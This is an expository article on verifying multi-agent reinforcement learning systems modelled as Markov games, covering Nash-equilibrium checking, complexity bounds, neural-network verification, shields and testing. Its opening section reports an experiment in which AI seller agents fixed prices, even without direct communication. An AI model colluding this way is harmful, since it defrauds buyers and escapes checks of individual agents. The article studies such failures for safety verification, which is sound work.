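# Verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning systems modelled as Markov games: open problems and computational limits

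## What does it mean to verify agents that learn in a Markov game?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-making programs, called agents, in a shared environment. Each agent observes the environment, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The standard mathematical model of such a system is the Markov game, in which all agents choose their actions at the same time and what happens next depends partly on chance. Verifying the system means proving that its behaviour has a precisely stated property, for instance that two delivery robots never collide. The difficulty depends on whether the verifier is given every agent's final behaviour, only the agents' goals, or only the rule by which they learn.

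Checking each agent alone does not show how the group will behave. In a pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight AI agents competed as sellers in a market game, each paying the same wholesale price and pursuing its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Testing one seller against a fixed list of competitors' prices would have found nothing wrong, because price-fixing requires coordination between sellers. The market was artificial, and Anthropic expects agents with more varied backgrounds to behave less alike, but testing agents separately can miss price-fixing however rarely it occurs.

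Some verification research checks agents one at a time. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, counts a cooperative team as free of violations if every agent satisfies its own requirement. That works when the requirement on the team is a list of requirements on its members, such as "no robot exceeds two metres per second". It fails for "no two robots collide". Suppose one robot always swerves to its own left when it meets another head-on, and a second robot always swerves to its own right. Each safely passes any robot with the same habit, but the two crash when they meet each other. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) list as an open question when agent-by-agent checks are enough to guarantee a team's safety.

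*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled group in a controlled setting. Such a test samples a finite number of runs, so it will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Verification instead proves properties of all the runs of a mathematical model, so its conclusions about the real system are only as reliable as the model.

### Markov games, policies and the chains they induce

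Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a current form of the definition. Leaving aside a rule for which actions are legal in which state, a Markov game with $m$ agents consists of

- a finite set of states $S$, with an initial state $s_0$;
- for each agent $i$, a finite set of actions $A^i$;
- a transition function $P$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the current state is $s$ and the agents take the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^m)$;
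- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R^i(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Play proceeds in rounds. In each round every agent picks an action without seeing the others' choices, the agents collect their rewards, and $P$ determines the next state. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

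With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, the model used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) contains a small game that will be our running example. A sender and a receiver want to transfer $n$ blocks of data over a noisy network. In each round, each agent either communicates or idles. If both communicate, the network loses the next block with probability $p$ and delivers it otherwise. The blocks must arrive in consecutive rounds, so the transfer restarts if a block is lost or either agent idles. The states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ count the blocks that have arrived so far, and once the game reaches $s_n$ it stays there.

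A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, from what the agent has seen so far. In much of the verification literature, a policy is called a "strategy" and a Markov game a "concurrent stochastic game". A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A policy with memory is a machine with its own internal states. In each round, it selects an action based on the game's state and its internal state, then updates the internal state. A stationary policy is such a machine with one internal state. Some goals require a machine with infinitely many internal states, which Gutierrez and colleagues allow.

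A joint policy contains one policy for each agent. Once it is in place, no choices remain in the game, only chance, and the result is a Markov chain: a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each state of the chain records the state of the game together with the internal state $q_i$ of every agent's policy. The probability that the game moves from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\sum_{a} P(s' \mid s, a) \prod_{i=1}^{m} \pi^i(a^i \mid s, q_i),$$

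that is, the chance of each joint action times the chance that this action leads to $s'$, added up over all joint actions. The chain can be much larger than the game. A game with 100 states and three agents, each with ten internal states, induces a chain with up to $100 \times 10^3 = 100{,}000$ states.

For the sender and receiver, take three blocks and a loss rate of $p = 0.1$, and suppose that both agents always communicate. The chain has four states. Write $E_k$ for the expected number of further rounds when $k$ blocks have arrived. Each round costs one and then leads onward with probability 0.9 or back to the start with probability 0.1, so

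$$E_0 = 1 + 0.9E_1 + 0.1E_0, \quad E_1 = 1 + 0.9E_2 + 0.1E_0, \quad E_2 = 1 + 0.1E_0.$$

Solving the three equations gives $E_0 \approx 3.7$. On average the noise costs the pair less than one extra round.

### Properties and model checking

A proof needs an exact statement of what is to hold. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite runs. It adds to the ordinary connectives "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time, chiefly X ("in the next state"), U ("until"), F ("eventually") and G ("always"). Two formulas show the main uses:

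- G ¬collision: at no point in the run is there a collision. This is a safety property, and a finite stretch of a run is enough to refute it.
- F delivered: at some point the data has arrived. No finite stretch can refute this, since delivery might still come later.

Operators combine. The formula G(sent → F received) requires that whenever an agent sends a message, some agent later receives it.

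Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a model of a system satisfies such a formula. For a system without chance, every possible run must satisfy it. For a system with chance, that requirement is usually too strong. In the sender and receiver game, there is a run on which the network loses a block in every round and delivery never happens, but this run has probability zero. From any state, the pair finishes within three rounds with probability at least $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the chance that it is still unfinished after $3k$ rounds is at most $0.271^k$. This bound is about two in a million for 30 rounds and tends to zero as $k$ grows. The formula F delivered therefore holds almost surely, meaning with probability one.

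Almost-sure delivery puts no limit on how long delivery takes. If each agent tosses a fair coin in every round to decide whether to communicate, a block arrives with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.225$ per round. The average time to finish rises from 3.7 rounds to about 112, but delivery is still almost sure. A quantitative property, such as "delivery within ten rounds has probability at least 0.95", distinguishes the two joint policies. Adalat and colleagues use probability thresholds of this sort on runs of bounded length.

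### Nash equilibrium and three verification questions

Model checking a Markov chain requires a joint policy. If the verifier knows only the agents' goals, it needs a criterion for choosing which joint policies to consider. The usual criterion is that the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

The definition of a gain depends on how the model expresses preferences. With rewards, an agent gains if its expected discounted return rises. Gutierrez and colleagues instead give each agent an LTL goal, and an agent gains only if its goal did not hold almost surely before the change and does afterwards, so raising its chance of success from 20 to 90 per cent does not count as a gain. An approximate version also matters in practice because learned policies are rarely exact. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount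 ε. The largest gain available to any single agent is called the exploitability of the joint policy.

The fixed-policy question is whether a property holds for a particular joint policy. Given the game and that policy, the verifier builds the induced Markov chain and model-checks it. *COOL-MC* (2026) does so for a single learned policy that schedules the maintenance of a network of bridges. The result covers only the policies checked and no longer applies once any agent is retrained. When the policies are neural networks, even the fixed-policy question takes a lot of computation to answer.

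The equilibrium question is whether the property holds in some or in all equilibria of the game. Here the verifier has the game and the agents' preferences but no policies. This suits systems whose agents belong to different owners, who will not disclose their policies and may replace them at any time. Researchers call this task rational verification or equilibrium checking, and *Rational Verification*, by Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, presents it as a counterpart of model checking. A positive answer is more durable than one about fixed policies because it still holds after any retraining that ends in an equilibrium. It also rests on a stronger assumption, that the agents play an equilibrium. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* associates optimal play in Nash equilibrium with agents that have unbounded computing power, which no real agent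 has.

The final question is whether the property holds while the agents learn and once they have finished, given the game and the learning rule. This is difficult to verify because every agent's environment contains the other agents. For agent $i$, the probability of the next state is an average over what the others may do, and that average shifts whenever they update their policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen and incorrect during a training run in which all of them change. One could in principle include the learning rule in the model and obtain a single Markov chain whose states record the current parameters of every policy as well as the state of the game. For policies with real-valued parameters, that chain has infinitely many states, and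 ordinary model checking does not apply to it.

### Membership, E-Nash and A-Nash

Three decision problems, each with a yes-or-no answer, make the equilibrium question exact. Gutierrez and colleagues state them for Markov games as follows.

- Membership: given a game and a joint policy, is the joint policy a Nash equilibrium?
- E-Nash: given a game and an LTL formula, is there a Nash equilibrium in which the formula holds almost surely?
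- A-Nash: given a game and an LTL formula, does the formula hold almost surely in every Nash equilibrium?

For membership, the given policies must have finite memory so that they can be written down as input. Checking whether a game has any equilibrium is a special case of E-Nash in which the formula is always true. With LTL goals and unbounded memory, existence cannot be assumed, because Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in every finite one-shot game, does not carry over directly. If a game has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every formula, so it makes sense to check existence first.

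In the sender and receiver game, both agents have the goal F delivered. If both always communicate, both goals hold almost surely and neither agent can gain by changing its policy, so this joint policy is an equilibrium. If both idle forever, no data moves and both goals fail. This is also an equilibrium, because no data would move if only one agent started to communicate, so neither can gain by changing its policy alone. A joint policy in which the sender communicates and the receiver idles is not an equilibrium, because the receiver would reach its goal by communicating too.

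For the property F delivered, the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no. Rational agents may complete the transfer, but their rationality doesn't guarantee it, even though their goals are identical. The "no" is more useful to a designer because it points to the deadlock that the design has to rule out. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a related system without this deadlock. Several servers exchange messages through inboxes of limited size, the network sometimes loses a message, and a server with a full inbox must read one. Each server's goal is that every message it sends eventually gets read. A server can achieve this without the others' cooperation by resending each message until it is read, so the answers to E-Nash and A-Nash are both yes.

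The way preferences are modelled also changes which joint policies are equilibria. The pair that toss coins and take 112 rounds are in equilibrium under the LTL goals, because delivery is almost sure anyway. If each agent instead receives a discounted reward on delivery, the coin-tossing pair are no longer in equilibrium, because either agent gains by communicating in every round, which doubles the chance that a block arrives.

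An answer about equilibria also doesn't determine what learners will do. Suppose two learning agents start out idle, and each tries communicating at random in one round out of twenty. Both try in the same round once in 400 rounds on average. They receive a reward only after three such rounds in a row with no lost block, which takes about 88 million rounds on average. Until then, neither agent has any evidence that communicating leads to a reward. Agents that explore this way would in practice never find the good equilibrium, even though it exists.

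### How hard is hard?

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory an algorithm needs as the input grows. In equilibrium checking, the input is the written description of the game together with its formulas. The classes below run from easiest to hardest, and each one except the last row contains all those above it.

| Class | What it contains | A standard example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems solvable in polynomial time | Can a system reach a given state? |
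| NP | Problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Is there a tour of these cities shorter than a given length? |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | LTL model checking |
| EXPTIME | Problems solvable in exponential time | Who wins from this position in chess on a board of any size? |
| 2EXPTIME | Problems solvable in doubly exponential time | E-Nash with LTL goals |
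| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm solves on all inputs | Will this program ever stop? |

For an input of size 10, a polynomial running time such as $n^2$ means 100 steps, an exponential running time of $2^n$ means 1,024 steps, and a double exponential running time of $2^{2^n}$ means a number of steps that is 309 digits long.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient algorithm for a hard problem would therefore solve every problem in the class efficiently. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it, so a completeness result gives both upper and lower bounds on the problem's difficulty. Gutierrez and colleagues proved that membership, E-Nash and A-Nash are all 2EXPTIME-complete for Markov games with LTL goals.

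Such results differ in how much they depend on unproved assumptions. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME and that EXPTIME is smaller than 2EXPTIME, so a 2EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time or exponential-time algorithm. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, so an NP-hard problem is known to have no polynomial-time algorithm only on the assumption that P differs from NP, which most researchers believe. All of these results concern the worst inputs of each size, so individual games can still be easy, as the sender and receiver game is.

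Even closely related questions can differ widely in computational difficulty. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studied whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within set limits. Depending on the kind of equilibrium and on how players value outcomes, the problem is complete for P, NP, PSPACE or EXPTIME, or is undecidable.

Another class, PPAD, contains search problems rather than yes-or-no questions, so it sits outside this ladder. For example, Nash's theorem guarantees that a finite game played only once has an equilibrium, so the problem is to find it. Problems in PPAD all have solutions for a particular reason, which can be illustrated by a huge network made up only of separate paths and loops, with one end of one path marked. That path must have another end, and the task is to find any path end other than the marked one. Following the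 path step by step always works, but the path can be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete. Researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but this too is unproved. If P equalled NP, every problem in PPAD could be solved in polynomial time.

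## How hard is it to check policies that are already trained and fixed?

Fixed policies are the easiest case to check. Once every agent's policy is known, the game becomes a Markov chain, which model checkers can analyse in time polynomial in its size. The task is still hard in practice because the chain can grow exponentially with the number of agents and because neural networks are difficult to analyse over a continuous range of inputs.

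### Checking the induced chain

Consider again the sender and receiver with three blocks and a loss rate of 0.1, and the requirement that delivery within ten rounds has probability at least 0.95. Let $x_k(n)$ be the probability that the transfer finishes within $n$ more rounds when $k$ blocks have arrived. Then $x_3(n) = 1$, $x_k(0) = 0$ for $k < 3$, and otherwise

$$x_k(n) = 0.9\,x_{k+1}(n-1) + 0.1\,x_0(n-1).$$

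Working upwards from $n = 0$ gives $x_0(10) \approx 0.995$, so the pair that always communicates meets the requirement. For the pair that tosses coins, the two coefficients become 0.225 and 0.775 and the answer is about 0.07, so that pair fails. Each additional round requires one pass over the chain's transitions.

To find the probability of a property without a time limit, such as F delivered, the model checker solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. For a formula with nested operators, such as G(sent → F received), it first translates the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks over the run whether a message is still outstanding. It then pairs every state of the chain with every state of the automaton. A finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting, so the model checker finds all such groups, determines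 which satisfy the formula, and computes the probability of reaching one that does. The time needed is polynomial in the size of the chain and at worst exponential in the length of the formula. Since most formulas are short, the size of the chain usually matters more.

### How the joint state space grows

Suppose each agent has 20 local states, such as positions, and five actions.

| Agents | Joint states | Joint actions |
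|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 400 | 25 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3,125 |
| 10 | about $10^{13}$ | 9,765,625 |

At one byte per state, a list of the joint states of ten agents would fill about ten terabytes, and the transitions would need far more. Benchmarks also grow this way as agents are added. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, use a game in which agents collect flags while avoiding cameras. It has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three.

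Fixed policies make the problem smaller than these figures suggest. If the policies are deterministic, only one joint action matters in each state, and the agents may never reach most of the joint states. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies this to games in which the agents move one at a time. Its procedure starts from the initial state, queries the network of the agent whose turn it is for an action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each added state until no new states appear, then passes the resulting Markov chain to an ordinary model checker.

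One of Gross's test cases was a simplified Pokémon battle between two trained agents. For an endgame with 20 hit points and one healing potion left, the chain had 6,720 states. The check took under seven minutes and gave a probability of 0.65 that the first agent uses its potion. A model of the same endgame that allowed every possible action ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. For the full battle, with 100 hit points, the model with every possible action also ran out of memory, and Gross's procedure had not finished after 24 hours.

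In another test, agents took turns choosing between two gambles. The full model could handle at most 23 agents, whereas Gross checked more than 100. The chain for 100 agents had only 100 states because the trained agents behaved very predictably, so this result doesn't show that 100 agents can generally be checked. A smaller game with more interaction produced a larger chain. In that game, three agents collecting coins on a four-by-four grid collided with probability 0.36. Their chain had 199 states, and the check took 47 seconds.

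If a policy is randomised, Gross's procedure checks only its most likely action in each state. Suppose the sender and receiver each communicate with probability 0.51 and idle otherwise. The procedure would treat them as always communicating and report an average of 3.7 rounds, although the pair actually needs about 100.

The same technique works when agents act simultaneously, as Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*. Their program queries every network in each state and combines the outputs into a joint action. They require the agents' observations to reveal the full state together, and they too replace a randomised policy with its most likely action.

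### What neural networks add

Building the chain state by state treats each network as a black box, which works as long as there are finitely many states. A robot that measures distances with a laser has a continuum of possible inputs, so the verifier has to prove a property of a whole region of inputs at once. Marzari and colleagues define the basic problem as deciding, given a network $f$, a region of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$, whether there is an input $x$ in $X$ for which $f(x)$ is in $Y$. In their example, $X$ contains every sensor reading close to "obstacle straight ahead", and the unsafe outputs are those in which "forward" ranks above both "left" and "right".

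Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that even this problem, with one network, one decision and no other agents, is NP-hard. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive, in which case the unit is active, and zero otherwise. For a fixed pattern of active units, the network is a linear function and the check is easy. But a network with $n$ such units can have up to $2^n$ patterns, and in the worst case the verifier has to check exponentially many of them. For 300 units, $2^n$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm avoids this kind of growth on all inputs.

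Verification tools check a trained policy network over a region of inputs in two ways. Exact solvers search for an input that produces an unsafe output and either find one or prove that none exists, which can take exponential time. Faster tools compute bounds that are certain to contain every output the network can produce on the region, but these bounds may be too wide. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, the network is safe on that region. Otherwise, the tool splits the region into smaller pieces and computes bounds for each.

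Some tools go further and map all the unsafe inputs so that developers know where to retrain, which is harder still. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while three approximate methods each found about 90 per cent of the unsafe region in under 13 seconds. The approximate methods' speed makes them useful for debugging, but each misses about a tenth of the unsafe region.

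### From single decisions to whole runs

Marzari and colleagues distinguish checks of single decisions from checks of whole runs. Most mature tools check single decisions. They can show that a robot facing an obstacle won't drive forward, but not that it will never collide, because the policy also determines which situations the robot gets into later. Over a run, small errors can also add up. A policy that errs once in 1,000 decisions has a 63 per cent chance of erring at least once in a run of 1,000 decisions, if the errors are independent. A robot that drifts one centimetre towards a wall at each step hits a wall two metres away after 200 steps, even if each step was within tolerance.

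The verifier's own approximations accumulate too. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small example: a recurrent network, meaning one that carries a memory from step to step. It has two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and a memory $z$ that starts at 0 and changes by the rule

$$z_t = \max\bigl(0,\; \max(0, x_2 - x_1) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\bigr).$$

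The first inner term can never exceed the second, so $z$ stays at 0 forever. A fast method that bounds each part separately uses only the facts that the first term is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so its upper bound on $z$ grows by 1 with every step. After three steps the bound is 3, so the method cannot prove that $z$ is at most 2. An exact solver proves this, but has to handle all the steps together.

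Hosseini and colleagues apply both methods to teams of recurrent networks, trying the fast one first. They prove that checking bounded properties, which cover a fixed number of steps, is decidable. The verifier copies the constraints for each step and passes them all to a solver. They also prove that checking LTL properties without a time limit is undecidable for these systems. This differs from finite Markov chains because a finite chain has to revisit its states, while a system that stores real numbers may never be in the same state twice.

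Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but individual cases can still be settled. Finding a run that returns to an earlier state before the pendulum has swung upright refutes "the pendulum eventually swings upright", because the system can repeat that loop forever. To prove "the pole always stays balanced", one can find a set of balanced states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. Hosseini and colleagues tested this second technique on a cart balancing a pole. For a network with two layers of 16 units, they proved that the pole stays balanced forever at each of four angle limits, taking less than 12 seconds for each. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the 10,000-second limit. Both networks have 32 units, so the number of units alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

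Their unbounded results are all for single agents. The multi-agent tests used teams of two and four agents moving towards landmarks. These tests covered only bounded properties, with each temporal operator extending at most nine steps ahead. Running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

Their guarantee also differs from one about a Markov chain because their environment model is non-deterministic, specifying what may happen but not how likely it is. A proof therefore covers every possible disturbance, however improbable. By that standard, F delivered fails for the sender and receiver, even though it holds almost surely. Some of their test environments involve trigonometric functions, which they replace with piecewise-linear approximations, so those proofs apply to the approximate environments.

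Marzari and colleagues discuss a further difficulty with recurrent policies, whose actions depend on memory. Only some memory contents can arise from a real history, and current tools can't determine exactly which, so they tend to include impossible ones and report failures that could never happen. Most multi-agent systems need recurrent policies because each agent sees only part of the environment and has to remember what it saw before. For cooperative teams, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as some agent choosing an unsafe action given a possible memory and its current observation. This definition lets a verifier check each agent separately, but it leaves out collisions between agents whose actions are acceptable individually. If some agents compete, the verifier must also allow for the worst an opponent can do, which is a different and harder problem.

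### Replacing networks with decision trees

Another approach is to replace each network with a simpler model and verify that model instead. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for teams of three, five and seven simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages from a vocabulary of 128, and have 200 steps to capture three targets. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 decisions of the trained networks and fitted a decision tree to each drone's behaviour. For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 per cent of the time. To reach this level of agreement, the trees relied on 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the raw observations alone, agreement was 78.2 per cent.

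The joint model of five drones would still have been too large, so they checked the drones in pairs. The chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for each pair:

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

A model of one pair has about 160,000 reachable states. Five drones form ten pairs, and seven form 21. The full check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety, and its collision probability was 0.3 per cent against a limit of 1 per cent. It captured all three targets less often than required, and its drones did not specialise enough in different roles.

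Whether a proof about the trees carries over to the networks depends on how much the 2.1 per cent of disagreements can matter. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound. If a tree disagrees with its network in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of decisions and a run has $H$ steps, then

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

With $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the last term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is useless here, as they acknowledge. It would guarantee a collision risk below 1 per cent only if a tree disagreed with its network no more than about once in 29,000 decisions.

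The evidence for the networks therefore comes from simulation. In 10,000 simulated episodes, the original networks collided in 0.2 per cent of runs, and their measured safety probabilities differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points. The agreement was looser for other properties, with the trees capturing all the targets in 43.8 per cent of runs and the networks in 48.2 per cent. These simulations are good evidence about typical runs but not a proof.

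The model of the trees also has a statistical part. When checking one pair, Farooq and Iqbal represent the other drones by their average behaviour, estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They put the largest possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs of a seven-drone team. They conclude that the total stays well below the 1 per cent limit, which is wrong because 1.68 points exceeds it. Their best estimate for seven drones is 0.41 per cent, and simulation gave a similar 0.38 per cent, but their worst-case argument does not establish that the team is safe. The problem is worse for larger teams, since at a collision risk of 0.03 per cent per pair, the 45 pairs of a ten-drone team add up to 1.35 per cent.

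The way the agents communicated also affected how easy they were to verify. Farooq and Iqbal trained two other kinds of team that exchange lists of real numbers instead of messages from a fixed vocabulary. These teams did the task about as well, but the trees matched their networks in only about 85 per cent of decisions, and verification took around three hours instead of 52 minutes. A developer who expects to verify a team can therefore make verification easier by choosing a fixed vocabulary before training starts.

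### Abstract models and shields

El Mqirmi and colleagues simplify the game before training instead of simplifying the policies. In their abstract Markov game, one state represents many similar states of the original, and one action represents a whole sequence, such as crossing a room. They proved that a certain kind of formula, such as "Agent 1 is eventually caught with probability below 0.15", holds in both games or in neither. The result doesn't cover properties with a deadline, such as "caught within ten steps", because one abstract action can take many real steps.

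In the flag-collecting game with three agents, the researchers generated 1,000 abstract joint policies and model-checked each one. Only one met all the requirements. They then trained neural networks under a shield, a program that monitors the agents' actions and blocks unsafe ones. Their shield blocked every action that departed from the chosen abstract policy and gave the agent a small penalty. In the abstract model, the second agent had a 29.7 per cent chance of being caught, just under the limit of 30 per cent. The trained agent was caught in 11.8 per cent of test runs. A lower figure is to be expected, because the safety check assumed that each camera had its highest detection rate.

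The method assumes that the agents cooperate fully and that the designer knows the layout of the rooms and correct upper and lower limits for the cameras' detection rates. The guarantee also depends on the shield, which El Mqirmi and colleagues switched off after training, reasoning that the agents had learned which actions were unsafe. After that, the evidence consists of test runs, because a network that behaved well under a shield may still act differently in situations that were rare in training.

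Leaving the shield on while the system operates avoids this problem, but creates others. The shield needs a correct model of the environment and has to act before the damage is done. To prevent collisions, it also needs advance information about several agents' actions, which is difficult to get if the agents belong to different owners. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated such shields mainly in small, discrete environments.

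### Testing trained teams

When developers cannot verify a system by proof, they can run it and look for failures. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call the search for a counterexample "falsification" in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, and class it as weaker than verification. Random tests are inefficient if failures are rare, so the main question is which situations to test.

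Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose tests by looking for disagreement between agents that each estimate how much reward they can still collect. Agents that share a reward should produce similar estimates. If one agent estimates 100 and another estimates 20 from the same starting position, at least one estimate is badly wrong, and the team may fail to coordinate. The method computes the estimates for a proposed starting position and runs the test only if they differ by more than a threshold, which is set so that about one position in ten qualifies.

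They tried this in four simulated environments with two to six agents. They counted a test as a failure if the team's reward was among the lowest 5 per cent seen in random testing. The best result came from a game in which one agent describes a target and another must find it. When the two agents had trained separately, a genetic search combined with the new method produced failures in 1,008 of 4,444 runs (22.7 per cent), compared with 1,250 of 25,000 (5 per cent) for random testing.

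The method doesn't work everywhere. In one three-agent configuration, adding it to random testing lowered the failure rate from 5.0 to 3.4 per cent. In a zombie-fighting game it made no difference, and in between 63 and 85 per cent of the failures the agents' estimates never diverged enough to trigger a test. A low reward is also only a rough sign of poor coordination, since one agent acting badly can cause it. In another game, two separately trained agents collided in 47.6 per cent of the failed runs, but also in 21.7 per cent of the others.

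Passing many random tests puts a statistical limit on the failure rate. If 10,000 independent random runs produce no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.03 per cent. Establishing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. This calculation is valid only for random tests. Testing suspicious situations finds more faults, but the share of those tests that fail isn't an estimate of how often the system fails in use.

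### When an agent changes

All of these results apply to one particular joint policy. Suppose a verifier has proved that the sender and receiver finish within ten rounds with probability 0.995, and the receiver's owner then installs a new version that idles every third round to save power. The three blocks have to arrive in consecutive rounds, so no transfer ever finishes and the probability drops to zero, although the sender and the network have not changed.

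When an agent's policy is replaced, the verifier can check the new combination of policies, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of ten agents has three versions in use, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint policies, each with its own Markov chain, and a future version could invalidate the result. A proof about fixed policies also doesn't show whether any owner has a reason to switch to a different policy. Checking that would require searching for that agent's best response.

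## Why does checking equilibria take doubly exponential time?

When a verifier is given only the agents' goals, it has to consider every policy that an agent might switch to and every way the others might respond. If each goal is an LTL formula that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, solving E-Nash and A-Nash takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm can do better. The formulas account for most of this time, and chance adds little. To reason about opponents, an algorithm has to translate each formula into a state machine that can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula.

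### Synthesis

In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied LTL synthesis, the problem of deciding whether some program satisfies a given LTL formula whatever inputs it receives, and of constructing such a program if one exists. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

Suppose the program controls a gate. In every round the environment shows it a badge number of five bits, $b_1$ to $b_5$. In exactly one round the environment also switches on a signal, *ask*. If the badge shown with the signal has appeared in an earlier round, the gate must open in the next round. Otherwise it must stay shut. In LTL, the requirement is

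$$\mathrm{F}\Bigl(\neg ask \wedge \mathrm{F}\,ask \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(b_i \leftrightarrow \mathrm{F}(ask \wedge b_i)\bigr)\Bigr) \;\leftrightarrow\; \mathrm{F}(ask \wedge \mathrm{X}\,open).$$

The left side holds if some round before the signal showed the same five bits as the round with the signal. The right side holds if the gate opens one round after the signal.

With 32 possible badges, there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, sets of badges that may have appeared so far. A program that always answers correctly has to distinguish all of these sets, because any two differ in some badge and the environment can ask about that badge. Lengthening the badges from five bits to six adds only one short clause to the formula but raises the number of sets to $2^{64}$, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

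The gate program is easy to write because it needs only 32 yes-or-no entries of memory. But an algorithm that goes through the possible contents of that memory one by one faces 2^32 cases. A person can see a shortcut for this formula, but the 2EXPTIME lower bound rules out an algorithm that finds shortcuts for every formula.

### From programs to equilibria

Synthesis becomes an equilibrium problem when we treat the environment as a second agent. The program's goal is a formula φ, and the environment's goal is ¬φ. If both agents use deterministic policies, each joint policy produces a single run, and exactly one agent achieves its goal.

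Suppose φ holds in some Nash equilibrium. The environment fails there and could not succeed by changing its policy, so the program's policy satisfies φ against every environment. Conversely, a program that satisfies φ against every environment forms an equilibrium with any environment policy. Such a program therefore exists exactly when the answer to E-Nash for φ is yes, or equivalently, when the answer to A-Nash for ¬φ is no. An algorithm for either problem would also solve synthesis, so both are 2EXPTIME-hard.

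The gate and its environment form an iterated Boolean game. Each agent in such a game controls some on-off variables, sets them in every round, and has an LTL goal about everyone's variables. The model has no randomness. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge proved in 2015 that, for these games, E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete but membership is only PSPACE-complete.

Membership is easier because the verifier already has every agent's policy. For each agent whose goal fails, it can search for a run on which that agent would succeed while the others keep to their policies. This search is ordinary LTL model checking, which needs only polynomial memory. In E-Nash, the verifier also has to work out how the other agents could act against an agent that deviates.

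### Why an opponent makes the automaton larger

In model checking without chance, the automaton that tracks the formula may guess. For the left side of the gate formula, it can guess in some round that the current badge is the one the environment will ask about, remember only that badge, and check the guess later. The automaton needs 34 states: one before the guess, 32 for the remembered badge, and one for success. A run satisfies the formula if at least one sequence of guesses succeeds, which is enough when the verifier is looking for a single run.

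In a game, the opponent can wait for the automaton's guess and then ask about a different badge. The algorithm therefore needs a deterministic automaton, which never guesses. A deterministic automaton has to track the whole set of badges seen so far, so it has at least $2^{32}$ states instead of 34.

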